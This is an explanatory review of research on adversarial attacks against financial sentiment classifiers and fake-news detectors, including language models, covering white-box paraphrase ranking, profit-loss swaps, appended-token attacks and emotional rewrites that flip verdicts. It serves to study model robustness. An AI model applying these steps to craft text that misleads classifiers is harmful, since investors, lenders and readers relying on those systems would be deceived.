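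Matera (2025) applied the idea to whole speeches in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*. In an earnings call, managers present the company's results to financial analysts, who then forecast its future earnings. Matera collected 35,203 calls and trained a model to predict those forecasts from the company's financial data and FinBERT's representation of the managers' prepared remarks with all numbers hidden. A second model used the same inputs to predict the company's actual future earnings.

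Llama 3, an open model from Meta, then rewrote the remarks to sound more optimistic, with instructions to keep the figures. A second copy of Llama 3 checked the rewrites, and Matera discarded any that it didn't clearly approve. The effect of the new tone is the difference between two predictions:

effect = prediction(financial data, rewritten remarks) − prediction(financial data, original remarks)

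The optimistic versions raised the predicted forecasts by an average of 34.88 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price. For a $100 share, that is about 35 cents of expected earnings per share. Predicted actual earnings rose by only 25.76 basis points, from which Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism. When the rewrites stressed risk, predicted forecasts fell by 9 basis points and predicted actual earnings by 41, which Matera interprets as analysts underreacting to uncertainty.

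The classifier's earnings prediction changed with the tone of the speech, although the company's real prospects were the same in both versions. The classifier had presumably learned that cheerful managers tend to report better earnings later. That pattern is worth learning from real calls, where managers know things that aren't yet in the accounts, but it fails when somebody adds the cheerfulness afterwards.

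The exact sizes warrant caution. No analyst read the rewritten calls, so the forecasts are a model's predictions of how analysts would react. The paper also gives the same 25.76 points for the effect of a more confident tone on earnings, which may be a copying error. More seriously, the rewrites didn't always keep the stated facts. In Matera's example of added optimism, a quarter "in line with our expectations" becomes an excellent one that surpassed them. An analyst would be right to respond to this new claim about the results. The second copy of Llama 3 may also have had the same weaknesses as the first.

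### Writing for large language models

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies now adapt their filings to large language models. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper about models that process a whole 10-K at once, supports the claim that companies adjust their writing to machines by citing Cao and colleagues, whose data end in 2019.

The same paper distinguishes finding a fact from using it. A capable model can quote a named item from a 10-K almost without error when asked, but that item may not affect its overall judgement of the company. If it often doesn't, a model could report the four-million-dollar shortfall when asked and still base its overall judgement on the tone.

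A company that wanted to exploit this could run drafts of its report through a language model and keep the version that gets the best assessment, since a list of 2,337 words would be little help. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that investor relations departments already test drafts on software this way.

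## Reworded earnings sentences and financial language models

Context-aware models such as FinBERT should avoid the weakness of word lists, and they do much better on ordinary wording. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, compared twelve methods on 2,264 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank that every annotator had labelled the same way. The Loughran-McDonald word list got 64.3% right and FinBERT 97.2%. About 61% of the sentences are neutral, so the word list did only slightly better than a program that always answered "neutral".

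FinBERT's score is also inflated. According to *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), FinBERT's developers fine-tuned it on 3,101 PhraseBank sentences, so it had already trained on much of the test. The score therefore doesn't show whether FinBERT learned to recognize good and bad financial news or only the PhraseBank's way of phrasing it. Finding out requires rewording the sentences without changing the facts.

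### Finding a damaging paraphrase

In *Battle of Transformers* (*Journal of Banking and Finance*, 2026), Leippold and Can Turetken attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, an open language model fine-tuned for several financial tasks. They took sentences from the PhraseBank and two other public collections, Twitter Financial News Sentiment and SEntFiN, and used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to paraphrase them.

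The newsletter writer tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the procedure in a review of the article. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The attack then compares each paraphrase with the original twice, using GPT-4o for one comparison and the target model's vectors for the other, and ranks the paraphrases by this ratio:

score = similarity according to GPT-4o / similarity according to the target model

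In an invented example, one paraphrase has a similarity to the original of 0.95 both as measured by GPT-4o and inside the target model, while another has 0.92 as measured by GPT-4o but only 0.60 inside the target model. Their scores are 1.0 and about 1.5, so the attack ranks the second paraphrase higher. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment hasn't changed, and the attack tries at most three paraphrases per sentence.

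Leippold and Can Turetken call this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access to the target model's internals. That access is easy to get for FinBERT and FinGPT, which anyone can download, but harder for a fund's private model. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct labels, a point Can Türetken (2024) makes about an earlier version of the method in *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*.

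The check on meaning is the weakest part of the design. Similarity scores can miss a changed figure. *FinNuE* (2025) reports that BERTScore, a popular measure based on such vectors, changes only slightly when the numbers in financial text differ. The only other check comes from GPT-4o, which also wrote the paraphrases. Human readers, like the students who judged the ironic reviews, would be a better safeguard.

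### How many verdicts changed

These are the results that tommijohnsen gives:

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original PhraseBank sentences | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Flip rate, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Flip rate, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| Flip rate, SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

The figures come from a review, but they are consistent with each other. When a classifier is right 97% of the time, nearly every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a 30% flip rate should lower its accuracy by a little under 30 points. FinBERT's accuracy fell by 26 points. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, describes the results similarly, with about 40% of verdicts changed and accuracy down by about 20%.

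FinBERT's starting score also matches Bisharat and Hean's result on sentences with unanimous labels. In *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), FinBERT scored only 89.0% on a larger set of 4,846 sentences that included some the annotators disagreed about. The attack therefore seems to have used the clear cases, so we can't blame the flips on ambiguous originals.

After the attack, FinBERT still scores slightly higher than the word list does on the original wording, but only ten points higher than always answering "neutral". Leippold's GPT-3 rewrites defeated keyword methods almost every time. Those rewrites covered only negative sentences, so the results aren't directly comparable, but reading words in context seems to remove much of the weakness to rewording.

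FinBERT may have flipped on some PhraseBank sentences because it had memorized the originals in training and failed when they changed. Memorization can't explain the Twitter and SEntFiN results, because FinBERT hadn't trained on either collection and flipped more often on both.

The flip rates come from a search for the wording that best misleads the classifier, so a journalist who rephrases a sentence for ordinary reasons would change fewer labels. Shroff paraphrased Yelp reviews without trying to fool a classifier, and fewer than one label in five changed. The texts and classifiers were different, but the comparison suggests that a sizeable share of the flips comes from choosing the paraphrase for its effect on the classifier.

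### Three kinds of sentence that mislead the models

Leippold and Can Turetken found three recurring weaknesses. One appears when a sentence compares figures without a word like "up" or "down":

- Operating profit rose to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million.
- Operating profit reached EUR 566 million, against EUR 515 million a year earlier.

A reader of the second sentence subtracts one number from the other and sees that profit is up by 51 million. FinBERT and FinGPT rely heavily on the verb, so without "rose" they tend to miss the improvement.

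*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) found something similar in forecasts of share returns. The forecasts came from a regression on the vectors that RoBERTa and Llama-2 produce for news headlines. In rewritten earnings headlines, changing the direction of the news moved the forecasts much more than changing the reported figures did. Some of that is reasonable, since an investor can learn little from a profit figure without knowing what the market expected.

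FinBERT can also misclassify sentences about shrinking losses. "The company narrowed its net loss to EUR 2 million from EUR 5 million" and "The company's net loss fell to EUR 2 million from EUR 5 million" report the same good news, but replacing "narrowed" with "fell" or "dropped" can change FinBERT's label from positive to negative. FinBERT probably classifies "narrowed" correctly because financial writers use it mostly for losses and deficits, whereas they usually use "fell" and "dropped" for profits, sales or share prices.

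The right label depends on the noun and the verb together:

| | rose | fell |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | good news | bad news |
| Loss | bad news | good news |

A program that only adds up word scores cannot correctly label all four combinations of "profit" or "loss" with "rose" or "fell". Let P, L, R and F be its scores for "profit", "loss", "rose" and "fell". Labeling "profit rose" and "loss fell" as good news requires P + R > 0 and L + F > 0, so the four scores must add up to more than zero. But labeling "profit fell" and "loss rose" as bad news requires P + F < 0 and L + R < 0, so the same sum must be less than zero.

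A neural network can do more than add up the scores of individual words, but it needs enough training examples to learn the exceptions, as it does with irony. If most of its training sentences are about profits and sales, it can classify most of them correctly by relying on verbs such as "rose" or "fell".

The third weakness is that a harmless word can be classified as bad news. A forecast that sales will be between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral. If the company writes that sales will "fall between EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion", FinBERT labels the forecast negative. A hurried human reader might also misread "fall" at first, but would understand it on reaching the range.

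These patterns don't cover every case. In the review's opening example, rewording "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" changes the label from positive to neutral. The new version has two words for upward movement, "increased" and "up", and it doesn't mention a loss or contain a misleading "fall".

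### Flips to neutral and to the opposite label

When FinGPT's label changes under attack, it mostly changes to "neutral". This happened to 35% of its positive labels on the Twitter collection and 36% on SEntFiN, while changes from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT's labels changed between positive and neutral in both directions, but they also changed from positive to negative fairly often, at a rate of over 20% on the PhraseBank.

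Can Türetken's thesis gives a second way to estimate the difference. It reports mean absolute errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If we number the labels −1, 0 and 1, a flip between neighbouring labels counts as 1 and a flip to the opposite label as 2, so

mean absolute error = flip rate × (1 + share of flips that go to the opposite label)

At the highest flip rates in the table, this is about a quarter of FinBERT's flips and perhaps a seventh of FinGPT's. The calculation assumes that the thesis used this numbering, measured changes from the original verdict and ran much the same attack as the article.

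For a fund that trades on the labels, it matters whether a wrong label is neutral or the opposite of the correct one. Suppose the fund buys EUR 1 million of shares after positive news and bets the same amount against them after negative news, and the share price then rises by 2%. The fund gains EUR 20,000 if the label is "positive", which is correct, gains nothing if it is "neutral", and loses EUR 20,000 if it is "negative". tommijohnsen therefore considers FinGPT safer than the flip rates alone suggest. That holds for this kind of trading, but not for a bank that uses a classifier to flag negative news about its borrowers, because the bank misses the warning whether the label becomes neutral or positive.

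Profiting from these flips is harder than producing them. As klementoninvesting notes, funds usually take their text from official news feeds and real Twitter data, so an outsider would have to break into the feed. A company could reword its own press releases, but it is less clear what it would gain. When Bisharat and Hean ran their twelve methods on 221 earnings announcements by 15 large American companies, none of the resulting scores was significantly related to the next day's share return.

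### Swapping profit for loss

In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) did the opposite of the paraphrase test. They reversed the financial meaning but kept almost all of the wording, then checked whether FinBERT's label changed as it should.

The experiment started with 657 sentences from the same three collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, picked out 317 that named a company and gave a figure for its performance. It then swapped the key term in each for its opposite, such as "profit" for "loss", "earnings" for "losses" or "revenue" for "cost". Its instructions were to keep every number, date and name. FinBERT gave 288 of the 317 altered sentences (90.85%) the same label as before.

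In one example, "Neste Oil reports operating profit rose to EUR 145m from EUR 112m" was reworded to say that operating *cost* rose by the same amount, and FinBERT still labelled it positive. FinBERT does respond to the noun in some cases. When "profit" was changed to "loss" in a sentence saying that operating profit at Marimekko, a design company, "grew to EUR 8.2m", the label correctly changed from positive to negative.

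Cioboata and Bildea write that the swap worked best on positive sentences, but their counts show the reverse. The label stayed the same for 94 of the 100 sentences that FinBERT had first labelled negative and for 191 of the 213 it had labelled positive. They also blame the network's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word affects the others, for focusing on verbs and numbers. This is still a hypothesis, since they leave a detailed analysis of attention to future work.

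A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report human labels for the altered sentences, and some swaps may not clearly reverse the sentiment. One altered headline reads "losses Dropped -16%", which literally means that losses rose. But imperfect swaps can't fully explain the result. Even if only half of the swaps truly reversed the sentiment, and all 29 changed labels were in that half, FinBERT would still have missed about 82% of the reversals.

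Neither test is conclusive alone, because a classifier that changes its label after a paraphrase may just be erratic, and one that keeps its label after a swap may just be insensitive to single-word changes. The table compares FinBERT with three hypothetical classifiers.

| | Label changes after a paraphrase | Label changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neutral" | 0% | 0% |
| Picks one of three labels at random | 67% | 67% |
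| Always identifies the sentiment correctly | 0% | nearly 100% |
| FinBERT | 30–54% | 9% |

FinBERT changed its label more often when a paraphrase kept the meaning than when a swap reversed it. Neither a fixed answer nor guessing explains this pattern, although a classifier that never changes its label would pass the paraphrase test perfectly and one that guesses would do fairly well on the swap test. Reliance on the verb would explain both results, because the paraphrases often replaced the verb and the swaps left it in place.

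The gap between the percentages exaggerates the point somewhat, because the paraphrases changed more words than the swaps did and the attack had selected them to mislead the classifier. A fairer comparison would use the same sentences with randomly chosen paraphrases.

### An attack that adds text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a stronger attack in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI. Their program searches for a string of tokens to add after the original text that pushes the target model towards a wrong answer. The string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent prose. On PhraseBank sentences, the attack succeeded against FinBERT 92.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for TextFooler, an older method that swaps in synonyms. The attack also worked on stock-prediction programs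 built on small general models, reducing the accuracy of one that used Qwen3-8B from 89.4% to 36.2%.

This is weaker evidence about tone because the added prose may contain new claims. Liu and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the original and attacked sentences, but similar sentences can report different facts.

### General language models

FinBERT has about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. Nobody seems to have run the paraphrase test or the swap test on a current general model. The paraphrase attack used GPT-4o, but it doesn't test that model, because GPT-4o filtered out every paraphrase whose sentiment it classified as changed, leaving only those it classified as unchanged.

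General models have often been tested on the original sentences. *FinSentLLM* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 95% for GPT-4o mini, depending on how closely the annotators had agreed, and slightly lower scores for GPT-5. FinBERT scored 88% to 97% on the same sentences. Bisharat and Hean found that Claude did about as well as the open general models, the best of which, a small version of Qwen 2.5, scored 92.1%. FinBERT's lead on these sentences is evidently weak evidence of how well it handles new wording, and we should be equally careful about the general models' scores.

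The closest test of general models so far covers only small ones. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial earnings announcements and asked six models whether the share price would react positively the next day. Each announcement included a comment such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement" or its pessimistic counterpart, and Khaybullina told the models in the prompt that the comment added no facts. She separately varied whether earnings beat or missed analysts' expectations. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the models' score for a positive reaction. The last column shows how often the models could tell a beat from a miss when asked directly, compared with 50% for guessing.

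| Model (billions of parameters) | Optimistic instead of pessimistic comment | Earnings beat instead of miss | Beat or miss identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55.2% |
| TinyLlama (1.1) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 30.4 | −0.2 | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7) | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7.6) | 9.8 | 86.8 | 95.8% |

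The four smallest models could barely tell a beat from a miss, which would explain why the earnings hardly affected their forecasts. Phi-3.5-mini usually identified the result correctly when asked, but an empty comment moved its forecast nearly seven times as much as the earnings did. *Reading Is Not Using* describes the same gap between finding a fact and using it, for annual reports. Only the largest model based its forecast mainly on the earnings, and the comment still moved that forecast by almost ten points.

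A forecast differs from a sentiment label, and an investor might reasonably expect upbeat commentary to lift a share price for a day. The answer format also affected some models. When Khaybullina swapped the letters that stood for "positive" and "negative", TinyLlama's preferred answer changed in 83% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the largest Qwen model.

The three Qwen models are too few to show that size alone makes the difference. Still, if a model with under eight billion parameters can follow the earnings this closely, the much larger models now in use can probably interpret a shrinking loss correctly. It is harder to guess whether they would also withstand paraphrases chosen to mislead them.

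## News articles rewritten in a different tone

A fake-news detector labels an article real or fake, so its output should depend only on the article's claims. A classifier that labels the sentiment of earnings sentences does have to use tone to some extent.

Many detectors receive only an article's text and can't look anything up. Unless they recognize a claim from their training, they can classify the article only by its wording.

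### Emotion as a sign of fake news

For years, researchers treated emotion as a clue to whether news was fake. *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (2022) describes fake news as more emotional or inflammatory than real news, with more disgust in fake political stories and more anger in fake health stories. The method in *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019) gives existing detectors extra inputs such as the article's emotion category, emotional intensity and sentiment score.

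Nokhbeh Zaeem, Li and Barber (2020), in *On Sentiment of Online Fake News*, tried to measure the connection. They gathered 95,638 labelled articles and posts and scored them with three sentiment programs. Negative items were more often fake and positive ones more often true. They expressed the strength of the link as

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in which the truer item is more positive, and D is the number in which it is more negative. The significant results ranged from 0.037 to 0.475, which means that when two items differed in both truth and sentiment, the truer one was more positive in 52% to 74% of cases, depending on the collection and the program.

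Nokhbeh Zaeem and colleagues also list earlier studies with conflicting results. Most found more negative sentiment in fake news, but Castillo and colleagues found that unreliable news had more sentiment of both kinds, especially positive. Two of the collections, PolitiFact (political news) and GossipCop (celebrity news), show why a single rule is hard to find. The table gives the share of items that were fake, with sentiment scored using the AFINN word list.

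| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 69% | 28% | 37% |
| GossipCop | 28% | 26% | 18% |

On PolitiFact, neutral items were the least likely to be fake. On GossipCop, positive ones were.

### How the articles were rewritten

A change of tone may mislead a detector even when nobody intends it to. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) describes a fake story that BERT detected in its original human-written form but missed after Llama paraphrased it. The paraphrase changed the story's sentiment, which may be why BERT missed it, but one example can't establish this.

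In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite each article three times, in a positive, a negative and a neutral tone. They instructed the model not to change any facts and not to summarize or expand the article.

The experiments used the same two collections, with equal numbers of real and fake articles. PolitiFact had 360 articles for training and 90 for testing, and GossipCop had 6,332 and 1,584. The test articles were newer than the training articles, as they would be for a detector in daily use.

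The main test used four detectors. Two were fine-tuned models, an ordinary RoBERTa and SheepDog, which is a RoBERTa trained to withstand changes in writing style. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were zero-shot classifiers that had to answer only "fake" or "real".

### Real news made negative, fake news made positive

Tahmasebi and colleagues first hypothesized that detectors associate a negative tone with fake news and a positive tone with real news. If so, making real articles negative and fake ones positive should mislead the detectors. The table shows macro-F1 before and after this change.

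| | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 | 59.82 | 74.05 | 57.96 |
| SheepDog | 89.92 | 78.44 | 77.08 | 70.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.66 | 67.74 | 54.38 | 50.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.40 | 53.25 | 46.82 | 41.35 |

RoBERTa lost 21.5 points on PolitiFact, while Llama lost only 4.9. The test set has 90 articles, so each is worth about 1.1 points and Llama's drop amounts to four or five articles. Llama's true drop may be twice as large, because the paper's counts of its changed verdicts imply a score of about 63 on the rewritten PolitiFact articles instead of the reported 67.74. RoBERTa's loss is still by far the largest.

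This may be because RoBERTa was fine-tuned on labelled articles from the same collections and could learn to use tone as a surface cue, while Llama was not trained on those labels.

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on articles whose tone correlated with whether they were true, then tested them on articles with the pairing reversed. Averaged over 16 datasets, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.1% under normal training to 9.1%. That is far worse than guessing, so BERT had evidently learned to sort articles by tone. DeBERTa, trained the same way, even improved on ordinary sentiment tests. Llama 3, which had no such training, fell only from 58.8% to 52.6%.

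Tone and truth are rarely paired so neatly in real collections. When Wan and colleagues selected unaltered articles that reversed the usual pairing, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on PolitiFact and from 89.7% to 31.0% on Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter. The test sets were small, but the results suggest that how much a detector learns to rely on tone depends heavily on the collection.

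The fine-tuned detectors mostly stayed ahead after the attack, except for RoBERTa on PolitiFact, which ended up below Llama. They stayed ahead because they had started much higher, and presumably also because they had learned patterns that remain after a change of tone, such as typical subjects, names and phrases.

Even the small drops for the zero-shot models can remove most of their advantage over random guessing, which gives a macro-F1 of about 50 on balanced data. On GossipCop, Llama fell from 4.4 points above that level to 0.4 points above it.

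### Counting the changed verdicts

Tahmasebi and colleagues recorded how Llama's label for each article changed after the rewrite, to find out which tone caused the errors. They describe each change with three letters, using R for real and F for fake. The first letter is the true label, the second is Llama's label for the original, and the third is its label for the rewrite. For example, RR→F is a real article that Llama labelled correctly at first but labelled fake after the rewrite, and FF→R is a fake article that it labelled real only after the rewrite.

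These are the counts for the 1,584 GossipCop articles, half of them real:

| Truth and verdicts | Neutral rewrite | Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR→R | 552 | 373 | 334 |
| RR→F | 81 | 260 | 299 |
| RF→R | 78 | 18 | 27 |
| RF→F | 81 | 141 | 132 |
| FR→R | 463 | 328 | 253 |
| FR→F | 62 | 197 | 272 |
| FF→R | 128 | 26 | 34 |
| FF→F | 139 | 241 | 233 |

To get the share of neutral rewrites that Llama labelled fake, go down the neutral column and add up the four rows whose code ends in F. That gives 81 + 81 + 62 + 139 = 363 articles, or 23% of the total. For the originals, add the four rows with F as the second letter, in any column: 78 + 81 + 128 + 139 = 426, or 27%. The same sums for real and fake articles separately give this table:

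| Version | Real articles labelled fake | Fake articles labelled fake | All articles labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Positive | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Negative | 54% | 64% | 59% |

A useful detector would have a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. With the original articles, the two numbers are only 14 points apart, which is already poor. With the neutral versions, the gap shrinks to 5 points, so Llama can barely tell real from fake. Changing the tone from neutral to positive raises both numbers by about 30 points, so the tone of the rewrite affects the label far more than the truth of the article does.

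The rewrites changed Llama's verdicts at similar rates whether the articles were real or fake. Among articles Llama had originally called fake, the neutral rewrite changed the verdict to "real" for 49% of the real ones and 48% of the fake ones. Among articles it had originally called real, the negative rewrite changed the verdict to "fake" for 47% of the real ones and 52% of the fake ones.

An overall score can hide changes in individual verdicts. Llama's macro-F1 was 54.38 on the originals and 54.29 on the negative versions, yet 632 of its 1,584 verdicts had flipped. The score barely moved because the new mistakes on real articles and the newly caught fakes nearly cancelled out. Wan and colleagues concluded from small drops in accuracy that untrained language models are robust to such cues, but accuracy can drop only slightly even when 40% of verdicts flip.

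Llama did better on PolitiFact. Before the neutral rewrite, it labeled none of the 45 real articles fake and caught 22 of the 45 fakes. Afterward, it labeled 5 real articles fake and caught 16 fakes, so it kept some ability to separate them. It may have more information about national politics than about celebrities and so need to rely less on tone, but these counts don't test that explanation.

To check whether rewriting alone would change the verdicts, whatever the tone, Tahmasebi and colleagues took the positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles and had each rewritten again in a neutral tone. Llama's macro-F1 on all three sets stayed within two points of its score on the first neutral versions. The final tone evidently mattered more than the number of rewrites or the tone of the first rewrite.

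### From "negative means fake" to "emotional means fake"

The positive versions looked much more fake to Llama than the neutral ones, although they should have looked more real if Llama associated only negative tone with fakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore replaced their first hypothesis with the hypothesis that detectors classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. They suggest this is because news agencies try to report neutrally, while fake news often uses strong emotion to persuade.

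The first hypothesis still explains a little. Negative versions got the label "fake" more often than positive ones, by 4 points for real articles and 8 for fake ones. These differences are small compared with the 30 points between neutral and positive versions.

If the new hypothesis is right, an attack would do more damage by making the fake articles neutral and the real ones emotional. Based on the counts, if the real GossipCop articles were negative and the fake ones neutral, Llama would classify 361 real articles and 201 fake ones correctly. That is 35% of the total, well below what guessing would achieve.

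Tahmasebi and colleagues also conclude that neutral articles are the hardest to classify, because Llama's macro-F1 is lowest on them, at 48.70 on GossipCop compared with 52.29 for the positive versions. But Llama separates real from fake just as badly in the positive versions, with 52.3% accuracy compared with 52.5% for the neutral ones. Its macro-F1 is lower on the neutral articles because it calls so few of them fake that it misses three-quarters of the fakes, which matters to someone trying to catch them.

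The paper describes the preference for neutral articles as a general bias of current detectors, but its own results for trained detectors don't support this. The table shows the neutral GossipCop versions again, with shares calculated from each detector's recall.

| Detector | Neutral real articles labelled fake | Neutral fake articles labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 1% | 4% |
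| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 20% | 25% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 45% | 87% |
| SheepDog, fine-tuned | 93% | 96% |

Qwen labeled almost all the articles real, while SheepDog labeled almost all of them fake. DeBERTa also tended to label articles fake, but its rate of "fake" labels was 42 percentage points higher for fake articles than for real ones. The neutral versions therefore contain information that a trained detector can use, though not necessarily information about whether the articles are true. AdSent, a version of Llama that Tahmasebi and colleagues trained on neutral rewrites, classified 79% of these articles correctly, compared with 71% for DeBERTa.

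SheepDog may have reached its verdicts by reacting to machine-written prose. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites research by Su and colleagues in which detectors mistook real news for fake after a language model had paraphrased it. The two zero-shot models treat an emotional tone as a sign of fake news, but the fine-tuned models don't clearly do the same.

### Did the facts stay the same?

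All these results depend on real articles still being real after the rewrite. To test this, one misinformation expert compared 30 PolitiFact rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. The expert marked a rewrite as a failure if any fact had changed.

All ten neutral rewrites passed. The negative rewrites had the lowest pass rate, 70%, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. For example, if a senator says "I welcome this bill" and the rewrite has her say that she reluctantly accepts it, the article misreports what she said even if the narration is accurate.

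Ten articles per tone is a very small sample. If seven out of ten pass, the true rate could be between about 40% and 89%, and even if all ten pass, it could be as low as 72%. The expert didn't check any GossipCop articles, although most of the counts come from GossipCop.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the two versions in each pair gave the same facts, and compared its answers with the expert's. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

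kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.66. This measure corrects for chance agreement, which is common when two judges approve nearly everything. If both judges approved 87% of the pairs, for example, they would agree on 77% by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 would mean they agreed on about 92%. Because so few articles were altered, a model can reach that level while missing some of the altered ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues say the model isn't yet a reliable substitute for a human judge.

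These checks cast doubt on the test in which real news was rewritten in a negative tone. If 30% of the negative rewrites contained a changed fact, 13 or 14 of the 45 real PolitiFact articles may no longer have been entirely true. The experiment still counted them as real, so a detector that labeled them fake was marked wrong for an arguably correct answer. RoBERTa's drop of 21.5 points corresponds to roughly 19 articles, so in the worst case faulty labels could account for more than half of it.

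The worst case is unlikely, because RoBERTa received only the rewritten text and could not detect that a quotation had changed. The harsher wording probably affected its output. The labels of the fake articles are also less likely to have become wrong, since changing a detail in a false story rarely makes it true. The drop is still evidence that tone matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison between original and neutral versions is more reliable, because the expert found no changed facts there.

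### A stricter test with newer models

In *MANTIS* (2026), researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and elsewhere repeated the experiment on the same test articles with stricter rules. They told the rewriting model, GPT-5-mini, to copy quotations word for word, keep the article's degree of certainty and change only the emotion. They made the fake articles neutral and the real ones more emotional, the more damaging combination according to the second hypothesis. The added emotion had to suit the event, so a real report of an accident became sadder or angrier.

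| Macro-F1 | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, emotion changed | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, emotion changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.6 | 85.5 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.8 | 89.9 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.7 | 60.0 | 48.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.5 | 66.5 | 54.9 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.4 | 58.4 | 53.5 | 51.3 |

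This confirms that emotion affects the zero-shot models' verdicts even when the quotations stay intact. Size gives little protection, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost nearly as much on PolitiFact as the small one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the newest of these models, lost the most, at 22 points. The effect also appears in Chinese, with four small zero-shot models losing 15 to 25 points on 1,350 posts from the social network Weibo.

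The fine-tuned models' scores, however, barely changed. RoBERTa had lost over 21 points on PolitiFact in the earlier experiment and lost nothing here. One likely reason is that this attack targets a preference for neutral articles, which the fine-tuned detectors may not share. The stricter rewriting rules may be another, if altered quotations and exaggerated wording caused part of RoBERTa's earlier losses. RoBERTa's training also differed between the two experiments, as its higher score on the original articles shows. Separating these explanations would require applying the stricter rules to the earlier attack, which made real news negative and fake news positive.

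The stricter rules probably also reduced the effect on Llama. Llama classified 51% of the altered GossipCop articles correctly, compared with 35% inferred from the earlier counts for much the same combination of tones.

*MANTIS* tested three kinds of rewrite, which changed an article's emotion, its writing style or the way it appeals for attention. Two annotators checked 60 pairs spread across the three kinds and agreed, after discussion, that 58 had kept their claims. Among the GossipCop articles that only one kind of rewrite caused Llama 3.1 8B to misclassify, 42 were misclassified after the change in emotion, 41 after the change in style and 82 after the change in the appeal for attention.

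### Four emotions, and celebrity news as hard news

In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite all test articles, real and fake, in one emotion at a time (joy, anger, sadness or happiness). On PolitiFact, SheepDog's F1 score fell from 88.7 to 84.2 for anger, 79.6 for sadness, 75.7 for joy and 70.2 for happiness. Cheerful versions lowered the score more than angry or sad ones, which again contradicts the idea that detectors simply associate negative tone with fakes.

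The scores for joy and happiness differ by more than five points, even though the two words mean almost the same thing. That difference can't have much to do with emotion, so it shows how much results on 90 articles can vary. The rewriting prompt also didn't tell GPT-4o to keep the facts. Guo and colleagues inspected some of the rewrites, without saying how many, and found that they generally kept the main claims.

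On GossipCop, none of the four emotions changed SheepDog's score by more than 1.4 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that celebrity news is already emotional, so added emotion has less effect. But they report only scores, and a score can stay stable even when many individual predictions flip, as Llama's did on negative articles.

Lai tested more capable models on GossipCop: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% of real celebrity gossip articles as fake, compared with 12.1% of real hard news articles. DeepSeek did the same for 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude and Gemini rarely labeled real articles of either kind as fake.

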